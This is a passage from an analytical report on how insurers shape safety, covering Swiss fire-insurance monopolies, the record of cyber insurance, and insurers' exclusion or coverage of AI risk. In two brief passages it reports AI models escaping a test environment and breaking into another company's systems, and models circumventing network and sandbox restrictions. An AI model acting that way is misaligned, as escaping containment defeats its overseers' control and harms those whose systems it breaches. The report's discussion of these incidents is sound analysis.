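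An ANI engineer's findings about a plant go to the plant, the pool and sometimes the regulator. The public cannot use them to compare plants, as car buyers can with crash ratings. An insurer of any size can recoup the cost of inspecting its own customers, whereas a boiler code or a fire brigade also helps its rivals. ANI engineers also serve on committees that write standards for the nuclear industry, but that is a small part of their job.

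### What a monopoly can do

Hofmann (2007), in *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly*, modeled why an insurer with no competitors might prevent more losses than competing insurers would when a danger, such as fire, can spread from one customer to another.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two workshops stand side by side and a fire would cost either of them $1 million. Each year, each workshop has a 2 per cent chance of starting its own fire and a 1 per cent chance of catching fire from a neighbour that has taken no precautions. Precautions cost $25,000 a year. They stop fires from starting inside the workshop but not from spreading from next door.

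An owner who pays for precautions alone reduces the expected loss by slightly less than $20,000, which is less than the precautions cost. If both owners pay, each reduces the expected loss by $29,800 and is $4,800 better off. Neither will pay first, and if one did, the other would do better to benefit without paying. Two insurers that each cover one workshop are in the same position as the owners.

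An insurer that covers both workshops can solve the problem by offering $27,000 off the premium to any owner who takes precautions. Each owner then gains $2,000, and the insurer gains $2,800 on each workshop. Hofmann shows that a monopoly can do this even when it has many customers who differ in ways it can't observe, because they reveal their differences by the policy they choose. Insurance has to be compulsory, though, because otherwise some owners would go without it and still benefit from the lower risk.

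Trout points out a weakness in the case for monopoly liability insurers. Where victims must prove negligence, courts tend to compare what a firm did with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the entire industry can limit its payouts by keeping that standard low. It has a reason to help the worst firms catch up but much less reason to fund research that would raise the standard for all firms. Under strict liability, the insurer pays whether or not the firm met the standard, so this problem largely goes away.

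### Public monopolies and private insurers in Switzerland

Switzerland is unusually well suited to comparing public and private insurers. Owners must insure their buildings against fire and natural disasters, buying from a public monopoly in 19 of the 26 cantons and choosing among private companies in the other seven. The public monopolies cover about 80 per cent of buildings, according to *Disaster Insurance in Switzerland* (2022).

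Trout cites *On the Efficiency of a Public Insurance Monopoly*, by the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner, as evidence that monopolies invest more in preventing losses. *Assessing the Efficiency of an Insurance Provider* (Jametti and von Ungern-Sternberg, 2003) has the most detailed figures. The table shows yearly averages for 1984 to 1995, in centimes per 1,000 francs of insured property (100 centimes make a franc).

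| | Public monopolies | Private insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 32.9 | 58.2 |
| Administration and sales commissions | about 6 | about 31 |
| Prevention | about 14 | about 6 |
| Premium | 63.9 | 108 |

The remainder went to reserves and profits. On a house worth 500,000 francs, the owner paid about 320 francs a year to a monopoly or 540 francs to a private insurer. About 70 francs of the monopoly's premium went to prevention, compared with 30 francs of the private insurer's. The private figure overstates what the companies spent voluntarily, because the law made them pay a tax of 5 centimes for firefighting and they chose to spend only about 1 centime beyond that.

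The monopolies' premiums fell by another 25 per cent between 1995 and 1999, to 46 centimes, while private premiums seem to have stayed about the same.

In the 1990s the economist Bernd Schips set out the private insurers' reply. He argued that both kinds of insurer paid out a little over half of their premiums in claims, so the monopolies were no more efficient and simply had safer buildings to insure. Jametti and von Ungern-Sternberg objected that this treats spending on firefighting as overhead, like advertising. They used records from the 19 monopolies to estimate what a monopoly would charge if it had the private insurers' level of claims. With prevention left out of the premiums on both sides, they estimated about 86 centimes, while private insurers charged 103, or 20 per cent more.

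Most of that gap comes from selling costs, since a monopoly does not need to advertise or pay brokers. *The Limits of Competition* (1996), an earlier article by von Ungern-Sternberg, also named sales and administration as a main reason for the higher private prices. These savings give a Swiss homeowner good reason to prefer a monopoly, but they don't show that monopolies prevent more fires.

The claims figures don't establish that, because the buildings differ in other ways. Lucerne and Zurich both have monopolies, but claims in Lucerne were more than three times as high as in Zurich. That difference, about 42 centimes, is much larger than the 25-centime difference between the monopolies and the private insurers. Several of the seven cantons with private insurers, such as Uri and Valais, are in the high Alps, where natural disasters are more common.

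Jametti and von Ungern-Sternberg therefore compared two similar cities on Lake Geneva. In Lausanne, which has a monopoly insurer, claims came to 21 centimes and prevention to 13. In Geneva, which has private insurers, claims came to 37 centimes and prevention to about 6. Lausanne's insurer spent about 7 centimes more on prevention and paid 16 centimes less in claims, so if prevention explains the whole difference, each extra centime saved more than two. But this is one pair of cities, and the claims figures cover ten years in which a few large fires could have changed the result. Some of the difference in prevention spending may also depend on who pays for the fire brigade, since a canton whose insurer contributes less may pay for firefighting out of taxes.

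The Swiss monopolies are also public bodies. Hofmann notes that they earn little or no profit and that the cantons regulate their premiums. They may spend more on prevention because public officials expect it rather than because it reduces their claims, so a private monopoly might act differently.

Germany had similar regional monopolies until 1994, when European Union rules opened the market to competition. Von Ungern-Sternberg reports in *Die Abschaffung der Monopole in der deutschen Gebäudeversicherung* (the abolition of the monopolies in German building insurance) that over the next five years premiums for small customers rose by about 50 per cent and insurers' payments towards fire prevention fell massively. He was not a neutral observer, having defended the Swiss monopolies against Schips, and other costs may have risen too. Still, the fall in prevention spending is what one would expect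 from the free-rider problem. Under a monopoly, the insurer that helped to pay for a fire brigade insured every building the brigade saved, but once the market opened, its rivals insured many of them.

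## Cyber insurance and its record on security

Cyber insurers, unlike Germany's building insurers before 1994, have always had to compete for customers. They cover a business's losses from computer failures and attacks, including the cost of lawsuits over stolen customer records, income lost while a network is down, and ransom payments. American officials once hoped that these insurers would promote computer security as fire insurers had promoted sprinklers.

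### From stolen records to ransomware

In the late 1990s insurers began to exclude some computer risks from their general policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington research centre. Separate cyber policies appeared around 2000. Demand grew after California passed a law in 2002 that made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. Many of those people sued, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs.

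This history comes from *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025). Daniel Schwarcz is the law professor who criticised the regulation thesis with Kenneth Abraham, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at Tufts University. They describe a meeting the Department of Homeland Security held in 2012 to find out how to make the cyber insurance market grow. Officials and insurers expected insurers to learn from claims which defences worked, offer discounts for them and update their advice every year, much faster than a regulator could.

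Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Insurers did not foresee the surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

The table uses figures from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents American state regulators. The figures up to 2024 are from NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025), and those for 2025 are from Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (2026). The premiums include cover that American firms bought from foreign insurers, but the policy counts do not.

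| Year | US cyber premiums | Change | Policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.07bn | +21% | 4.0m |
| 2021 | $6.54bn | +61% | 3.7m |
| 2022 | $9.69bn | +48% | 3.9m |
| 2023 | $9.84bn | +2% | 4.4m |
| 2024 | $9.14bn | −7% | 4.4m |
| 2025 | $9.46bn | +3.5% | 5.8m |

The growth in 2021 and 2022 came from higher premiums, not more customers. American insurers collected about $690 per policy in 2020 and about $1,860 in 2022.

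Prices have since fallen, and in the first quarter of 2026 American insurers cut them for the eighth quarter in a row. Claims and legal defence took 53 per cent of premiums in 2025, the highest share since the ransomware surge, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* warns that continued underpricing could end in another sharp correction. El Español's *El auge de los ciberataques dispara el mercado de los ciberseguros* (2026) gives an estimate of about $16.6 billion for worldwide cyber premiums in 2026, about a twentieth of what Americans alone paid for private car insurance in 2023.

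### What insurers asked of their customers

A company that wants cyber insurance usually fills in a long questionnaire about its security. The insurer asks whether it encrypts its data, how quickly it installs software updates and whether it uses multi-factor login, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A company can give good answers to all these questions and still be exposed, for example because it forgot to turn on multi-factor login for some old accounts.

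After the ransomware losses, insurers became stricter. Many would not quote a price to a company without multi-factor login, according to Leader's Edge (2026), a trade magazine. Some gave discounts for software that monitors each computer for signs of an attack. Most insurers now require some combination of multi-factor login, monitoring software, backups that an attacker cannot reach, and a written plan for responding to a breach, according to *The Tightening Gate*, a law firm's note in National Law Review.

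Insurers can also check some answers themselves. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (2025) describes "outside-in" scans, in which sensors on the public internet probe a company's network for weaknesses, and "inside-out" scans, which use sensors within the network. An outside-in scan needs little help from the customer, and the insurer can repeat it during the year, but it cannot show how well the company has set up the defences behind its perimeter.

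An insurer may refuse a claim if the customer misdescribed its security. In 2024 American insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without paying and paid 9,941, and they blame many refusals on poor security, false statements and late notice. However, 10,802 of the unpaid claims were on excess policies, which pay only after another policy has run out, so many of those losses were probably too small to trigger them. Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026) reports that Willis, an insurance broker, studied 5,500 claims and found that insurance adequately covered more than 95 per cent of the average data breach loss. Willis earns money from selling cover, but its figures suggest that careless customers have less to fear from a refusal than the number of unpaid claims implies.

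Insurers also organise the response to an attack. The customer calls a hotline, usually run by a law firm, which recommends investigators from a list the insurer has approved. Woods, Böhme and colleagues found in *Lessons Lost* (2023) that investigators typically cut their fees by 30 per cent to get on such a list.

Many policies also cover ransoms. One investigator described a regular arrangement in which one firm investigates the attack, a second negotiates with the criminals and a third makes the payment. Paying may be the cheapest way to settle one claim, since a long shutdown can cost more than the ransom. But each payment gives criminals a reason to attack someone else, often another insurer's customer. An insurer that refused to pay would bear the whole cost of refusing, while its rivals would share the benefit of discouraging attacks.

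### Why insurers seldom see breach reports

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurance has helped companies cover the costs of attacks and limit their liability but has done little to make them more secure. They expect the same of AI insurance. They write that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may save nothing. Insurers could inspect customers more closely, but brokers and customers want a quick, unintrusive process, and a demanding insurer may lose business to a rival.

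Insurers also learn little from the attacks they pay for. The evidence comes from interviews by Woods, Schwarcz, Wolff and colleagues with 69 people: 28 lawyers, 20 investigators, 16 people from the insurance industry and five others. The researchers then asked practitioners to correct their 12 general findings about insurers, and dropped one.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, so a report that blames a breach on out-of-date software would help customers suing over stolen data. Lawyers can often keep such findings from the other side if they hire the investigators themselves, because the work then counts as part of their legal advice. Courts do not always accept this, so many lawyers also tell investigators not to write a report. One said that three-quarters of their cases used to produce a written report, but at least three-quarters did not after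 a court ruling about a breach at the bank Capital One. Another person described a long argument over whether a report could include the words "the server was vulnerable".

One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigators' report in fewer than 5 per cent of its claims. When Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods asked why insurers accept this, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), insurers replied that they pay for the lawsuits as well as the clean-up, so a leaked report would harm them too. Some people in the industry added that an insurer that demanded reports might lose customers. Underwriters were keener to see the reports than claims staff were. One underwriter had rebuilt the company's approach to ransomware after 2020 from "my understanding and not from real data".

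Here the legal defence reduced the cost of one lawsuit, but it also deprived the insurer of information that could have helped it prevent later breaches.

The interviews are good evidence of how insurers, lawyers and investigators work. They can't show whether insurance leads companies to suffer more or fewer attacks, and Woods and colleagues doubted that the people they interviewed could judge this. Practice was also changing when the interviews ended in 2022. One foreign insurer had obtained the report on an incident by refusing to pay the claim until it saw it. Another had drafted a policy that would require customers to hand over every report, but was not yet pressing them to accept it.

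### Signs of better security

CSIS gives insurers more credit, arguing that federal cybersecurity laws covered only parts of the economy, so underwriters' requirements determined corporate security practices. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' caution with making multi-factor login standard. Insurers probably sped its spread, since companies that needed cover had to adopt it, though many would have done so eventually because of the attacks. Even CSIS says that the market matured without a way to verify customers' security.

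The support insurers provide after an attack is easier to defend. Small companies often have no plan for a breach, and an insurer's hotline gives them experienced help at a negotiated price. Woods and colleagues compare this help to London's first fire service, which insurers created. It also resembles the Cincinnati salvage corps, because both limit losses that have already begun.

Claims figures are mixed. Among Chubb's customers with revenue of $1 billion or more, claims fell from about 15 to about 10 for every 100 policies, but the average claim doubled from $2.2 million to $4.4 million. The cost per policy therefore rose by a third, from about $330,000 to about $440,000. For small and midsize companies, the average claim fell by a third, to $142,000. Across all American insurers, the number of claims rose by 20 per cent in 2025.

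Criminals are also collecting less from each victim. The average ransom paid by American clients of the broker Aon fell by 77 per cent in 2024, which NAIC attributes to better security and negotiation. National Law Review quotes an estimate that only 28 per cent of ransomware victims paid in 2025, a record low. Police action and companies' growing reluctance to pay both contributed.

None of these figures compares companies that adopted a safeguard because an insurer required it with similar companies that did not. Such a comparison would be hard to make fairly because, as with the Factory Mutuals, companies willing to meet an insurer's conditions may have been more careful to begin with. The American Academy of Actuaries says that data linking a company's security to its chance of an attack is still limited, so insurers may not know which of their requirements work.

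### Cyber Catalyst and CyberAcuView

Insurers have twice tried to pool what they know. One attempt was Cyber Catalyst, which the insurance broker Marsh launched in March 2019 (Marsh, 2019). Eight insurers, including Allianz, Beazley, Munich Re and Zurich, judged security products, with Microsoft as their technical adviser. Marsh ran the programme but took no part in the judging. Makers submitted more than 150 products, according to Insurance Journal (2019), and the insurers approved 17.

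The approval rate was about one in nine, compared with one in two at the early Underwriters Laboratories, but approval meant less. According to Marsh, it was the insurers' shared opinion that a product could be effective, not a guarantee or certification. The insurers gave no ratings, so buyers could not compare the approved products. A company that used one "may be considered" for better policy terms, according to Claims Journal's *17 Cybersecurity Products the Cyber Insurance Industry Says Are Worthwhile* (2019). The research firm Forrester complained in *Cyber Catalyst Brings Minimal Value To Businesses* that nobody had said how much premiums would fall.

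Marsh announced a second group of 15 in January 2021 (Insurance Journal, 2021) and does not seem to have announced another since. Without a clear discount, buyers had little reason to look for the label, so makers had little reason to seek it. UL's label, by contrast, was worth paying for because insurers and city inspectors acted on it.

The second attempt, CyberAcuView, was a company for pooling data. AIG, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb, The Hartford, Liberty Mutual and Travelers founded it in June 2021 and own all of it, according to Carrier Management (2021). The insurers said it would analyse their combined data under strict antitrust review.

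In 2023 CyberAcuView and Perils, which supplies data on insured catastrophes, launched an index of insured losses from large cyber incidents. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the index would cover events that cost American insurers more than $500 million in total, and that subscribers would receive the estimates. An index like this helps insurers and reinsurers measure the losses from a disaster, but it doesn't show companies which software to avoid. It is unclear what else CyberAcuView has produced or how active it still is.

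Its founders wrote about 30 per cent of American insurers' cyber premiums in 2024, while the car insurers' data institute, HLDI, has records from about 85 per cent of its market. A private firm, NetDiligence, does publish pooled claims data, and its *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, sorted by cause and by the kind of data exposed. To learn which defences work, researchers would also need to know which ones each victim had in place, but lawyers often keep that out of the record.

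### Why no laboratory emerged

Cost does not explain why cyber insurers have no shared laboratory. A body with the same budget as IIHS, the car insurers' crash-testing institute, would cost American cyber insurers about 36 cents per $100 of premium. Car insurers pay one cent, but 36 cents is still a small charge.

Free-riding explains more. American insurers pay roughly $4 billion a year in cyber claims and related legal costs. Chubb, the largest cyber insurer, has about 8 per cent of the domestic market. If it alone funded the $30 million testing programme in the earlier example, and the programme cut the industry's costs by 1 per cent, Chubb would save little more than $3 million a year. It would take about nine years to recover its money, provided its premiums did not fall.

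Reinsurers have more at stake. Insurers pass 50 to 65 per cent of cyber premiums to them, and five companies write about 62 per cent of cyber reinsurance, according to figures that the NAIC quotes, so those five carry about a third of the world's insured cyber risk. If half of all premiums go on claims, a 1 per cent cut in claims worldwide would save the five about $28 million a year, nearly the cost of the programme. They could have paid for a laboratory together, so free-riding among insurers cannot be the only obstacle.

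Attackers also make security harder to test than fire safety, because a criminal who finds one weakness closed can try another. The average time that attackers take to exploit a software flaw fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 10 hours, according to a security firm's estimate that Hinton reports. Claims Journal's *AI Use in Cybersecurity Could Show Holes in Short Term, Says Fitch* (2026) reports the rating agency's warning that AI may widen attackers' lead for a while, because it finds flaws faster than companies can fix them. A laboratory would have to retest products constantly, which raises the cost of testing. Testing would still have some use, since some precautions, such as offline backups, limit the damage however the attacker gets in.

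The lack of data is probably a bigger obstacle. Car insurers' claims records name the model of every car, so HLDI could rank models by their losses without crash tests. Cyber insurers would need to know which products and settings failed, but few breach reports reach them. Insurers' computer systems often have no place to record such details, and insurers classify incidents differently from one another. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff think such reporting could have begun 20 years earlier if officials had not relied on insurers to collect the data.

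Competition made insurers reluctant to ask customers for more. Multi-factor login became a condition of insurance around 2021, when cover was expensive and hard to get and insurers had the most power over customers. Insurers still require it even though prices have since fallen, but competition discourages the closer inspections that would show whether customers do what they say.

Insurers also bear little of the total damage. Insurance covers only about 1 per cent of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents, according to Hinton, so a test that prevented $100 of losses would save insurers about $1. The share is low partly because few small companies buy cover. Many insurers also exclude attacks by foreign states and attacks on critical infrastructure, which could cause losses for thousands of customers at once.

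In October 2026 hackers shut down the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets by breaking into controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss. Ordinary cyber policies often exclude physical damage, and property policies that cover spoiled food often exclude cyber attacks. The supermarket chain Intermarché said its insurance did not cover the incident. A testing laboratory could have examined the controllers before the attack, but an insurer that had excluded the loss had no financial reason to test them.

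## General insurers' exclusion of AI from their policies

General insurers, which sell ordinary business policies, now have to decide whether to exclude AI too. Most of them already insure it unintentionally. If they exclude it, they will have as little reason to test it as insurers had to test the supermarkets' refrigeration controllers.

### Silent cover

Most business policies use wording that predates generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images or code. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone, damages their property or harms them in certain other ways, such as defamation. It usually doesn't matter what tools the business was using. If a shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two cleaning products that produce a poisonous gas, the shop's insurer will probably have to pay. The shop pays nothing extra for this "silent cover" because the insurer didn't consider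 chatbots when it set the premium.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) estimates that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent in March 2026. Trout's employer, AIUC, led the report, and its co-authors include researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse every claim. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, attributes a similar figure for all insured AI risks to the insurance broker Aon. Three Aon employees co-wrote the AIUC report, so both figures probably come from the same estimate. AIUC and Aon both stand to earn more if insurers replace silent cover with policies written for AI.

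The estimate is still plausible, since policies that name AI are new and few. But the total it is a share of is unknown, because insurers rarely ask customers how they use AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's insurance market, whose organisers warned that most answers were based on opinion, not data. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing AI agents.

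In a 2026 survey by Gallagher, another broker, one in five insurance professionals said that customers had already suffered losses linked to AI (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*).

Silent cover exposes insurers to AI losses without giving them the information that would prompt them to act. Car insurance claims record the model of car, but an AI loss may arrive as a cyber claim, a professional negligence claim or a lawsuit against a company's directors, and the insurer may never record that AI was involved. An insurer that doesn't know how much it loses to AI can't tell whether a test would pay for itself.

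### The exclusion forms

An insurer that notices its policies silently cover AI can charge for the risk, try to reduce it or exclude it. Excluding it is the cheapest option. Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered them optional forms that exclude generative AI. The table, based on Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), shows the forms' effects.

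| Form | What it removes if generative AI is involved |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, from the part of the cover that deals with products and finished work |

If its policy included CG 40 47, the shop would have to compensate the poisoned customer itself. Under CG 40 48, the insurer would still pay that customer, but not a rival the chatbot had defamed.

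The ISO definition covers any machine-learning system that can "create content or responses". Trout and colleagues point out that this puts a chatbot that answers a question in the same class as an agent that plans and acts for hours. ISO may separate the two. According to CSIS, Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was drafting exclusions for AI agents. Eleven days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. In October, a Verisk spokeswoman said that Verisk was still considering the new exclusions.

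Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. W. R. Berkley introduced one for policies that cover company directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans. It bars claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a policyholder could lose its cover merely because someone suing it alleged that AI played a part. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a guide by the law firm Fenwick, warns that insurers may also reduce cover less visibly, by narrowing a definition or changing the basic form, and that a customer may discover the gap only when it makes a claim.

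### Permission to exclude and actual use

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before they use it. In April 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. The insurers that asked included Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

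Neither the approval rate nor the number of filings shows how many policies now exclude AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes the same number as exclusions "in force". But if 48 insurers each filed one form in all 49 states, they would produce 2,352 filings, and each insurer could then add the form to every policy it sells or to none.

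Evidence suggests that insurers have so far held back from excluding AI, at least in general liability. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, though a spokesman later said that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, did not know in July how many insurers were using them. Bloomberg Law refers to a "limited rollout" of AI exclusions. Professional liability insurers seem to have moved faster. Rosanes cites research by the broker Willis, which found that between January 2025 and January 2026 their policies went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely.

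CSIS also presents a chart as showing that insurers are retreating from AI. The chart compares 14 kinds of AI loss with eight types of business policy, and 90 of the 112 combinations are excluded. The Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, adapted it from work that Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its forms. Many of the combinations would be uncovered even if AI weren't involved, because each type of policy covers only a few kinds of loss. For example, an employment policy doesn't pay for a product recall, whether or not AI caused the fault.

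Insurers hold back from excluding AI partly because they fear losing customers. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who runs the insurance business of Marsh, the largest broker, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed AI exclusions. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, also criticised broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh works for the buyers of insurance, so its position is unsurprising, but it can move a lot of business to other insurers.

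A hypothetical example shows how much this threat matters. Suppose an insurer makes a profit of $50 million a year and AI claims cost it $10 million. If it excludes AI and keeps its prices and customers, its profit rises to $60 million, less a small administrative cost. A testing programme that prevented a tenth of those claims would save only $1 million, before the cost of the tests. Excluding AI is therefore much more attractive than testing it, unless customers object. If more than one in six of them left, the insurer would earn less than before.

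Competition could therefore keep AI in ordinary policies. In cyber insurance, however, competition also discouraged insurers from inspecting their customers closely, and an insurer that keeps covering AI to please its customers may be just as reluctant to ask how they use it.

### Is AI insurable?

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI and concluded that it does worst on three: the largest possible loss, the size of the average loss, and information asymmetry, meaning that customers know more about their own risk than the insurer does. The table gives all nine, with the reasoning from the Geneva Association's full report.

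| Criterion | What insurers need | The difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance, at a predictable rate | Without systematic checks, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| Largest possible loss | A loss the insurer can afford | One failure could disrupt services on a huge scale |
| Average loss | Moderate claims | Fines and damage to reputations could make claims very large |
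| Frequency | Enough losses to estimate the risk | There is little data yet, though there should be enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | Customers who know little more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check customers' systems and safeguards |
| Premiums | A price that covers claims and that customers can afford | Uncertainty pushes up the price, which hurts small firms most |
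| Policy limits | Limits high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover that society accepts | AI can produce harmful or biased content |
| Law | Clear legal rules | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

The Geneva Association calls its verdicts "inherently subjective" and did not base them on loss data. Still, the claims so far support its verdict about average losses. A tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger 812 Canadian dollars because the airline's chatbot had invented a refund policy, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. An insurer can't set a sensible premium from the average of losses that differ this much.

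Independent testing would help most with information asymmetry, because an insurer that could see test results would know more about what it was insuring and could charge careless customers more. Tests might also reduce the largest possible loss by finding a dangerous fault before thousands of companies had started to use the model, though no test can rule out such a fault. Insurers that want to sell AI cover but cannot yet price it have the most to gain from testing, while those that intend to exclude AI don't need the results.

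The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 businesses in six countries. More than 90 per cent said they would value insurance for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10 per cent more for it, though the association warns against taking that willingness at face value. More than 60 per cent of the medium and large firms thought their existing policies already covered the risk. If they are right, many are relying on silent cover, which their insurers could remove at the next annual renewal.

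### One fault in a widely used model

Correlated losses make it especially hard for an insurer to limit its largest possible loss. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80 per cent of the market for the models that businesses build on. A fault in one company's model could therefore affect a large share of an insurer's customers at once.

Suppose 10,000 accounting firms use the same model to prepare tax returns, and one insurer covers them all. If each firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of making a mistake that costs $1 million, and the mistakes are unrelated, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million. It will almost never see more than 130 claims.

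Now suppose that the firms make no unrelated mistakes, but that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that an update makes the model misread one tax rule. If that happens, all 10,000 firms file wrong returns. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the full $10 billion falls due at once. An insurer that charged only the average would need a century of premiums to pay it. Reinsurance would not solve the problem, because the same update would harm other insurers' customers and reinsurers would receive all the claims together.

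AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Something similar happened with ordinary software in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers at businesses around the world.

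### The developers' own cover

The companies that build these models are also short of insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Aon had arranged cover of up to $300 million for OpenAI against emerging AI risks. The amount may be lower, since Semafor notes that the newspaper's sources disagreed about it. Anthropic's copyright settlement, which it is paying partly from its own funds, is five times the $300 million figure. OpenAI faces copyright suits from the New York Times and from authors, and a wrongful death suit from the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT.

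The figure is more than a year old, but the shortage remained in October 2026. In the Wall Street Journal article, insurers that specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens, and perhaps hundreds, of billions of dollars. These insurers sell AI cover, so they have reason to stress the danger. George Lewin-Smith, who runs one of them, Testudo, said the developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it, but nobody does.

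Anthropic's stock-market filing helps explain insurers' caution. It discloses that models have been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions", and concedes that developers cannot fully control what a model does. Bloomberg Law notes that some policies written for AI exclude "black-box" systems, which the customer cannot explain. Such a policy might not cover a developer's main risk.

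Developers have therefore considered insuring themselves. According to the Financial Times article *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money for claims and had discussed creating a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers. The parent company funds the captive and pays it premiums, and the captive pays the parent's claims. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks since the 2010s. CSIS describes a captive as a partition within the company's balance sheet, because the group still bears the loss.

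A developer with a captive has a reason to test its models, because it saves money whenever it prevents a claim. It would have the same reason without the captive, and the captive gives no outsider a stake in whether the developer tests honestly. But if the captive bought reinsurance, the reinsurer would have its own money at risk and could ask to see the test results.

Developers also limit their losses by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A firm that pays $50,000 a year and loses $2 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $50,000 from OpenAI. The big developers do promise to cover customers against some copyright claims. Members of the public never agreed to the cap, so they can still sue the developer if they are harmed. But much of the remaining loss falls on the customer and,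 if the customer's policy doesn't mention AI, on its insurer, which has probably never examined the model.

### Exclusion as a first step towards specialised cover

Some people in the industry think exclusions will lead to more AI insurance. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer who has advised insurers on the new wording, says they are repeating what they did with cyber risk, which they excluded before selling separate policies for it. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover they lose.

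Some insurers are already moving to cover AI explicitly. In March 2026 HSB, the successor of Hartford Steam Boiler, began to offer small businesses cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury caused by AI, the same three kinds of harm that CG 40 47 excludes. From January 2027 the cyber insurer Cowbell will sell a separate policy for businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. Separate policies would also state explicitly how they cover AI. An insurer that sells one has to ask how the customer uses AI, and its claims records show how much AI-related claims cost.

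Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become an ordinary purchase, and AI is spreading much faster. The new AI policies are also small, with limits of up to about $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe exclusions as "a market exit", because an insurer that stops paying AI claims also stops learning from them and may find it no easier to return later. Even if AI insurance develops as cyber insurance did, it may not produce a shared laboratory, because cyber insurers never founded one.

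The new policies may also leave out the correlated losses. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to cover AI, advise them for now to exclude losses that start with a fault in the underlying model. An insurer that took this advice would have a reason to test how each customer had set up its AI, but much less reason to test the model that all its customers share. It would also need detailed logs from customers to enforce the exclusion, since without them it often could not tell whether the model or the customer's settings caused a loss.

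## Specialist AI insurers and the tests they require

A few specialist insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI, and some of them examine a customer's system before insuring it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, wrote a standard for AI agents, tests agents against it, certifies the ones that pass and arranges insurance for them.

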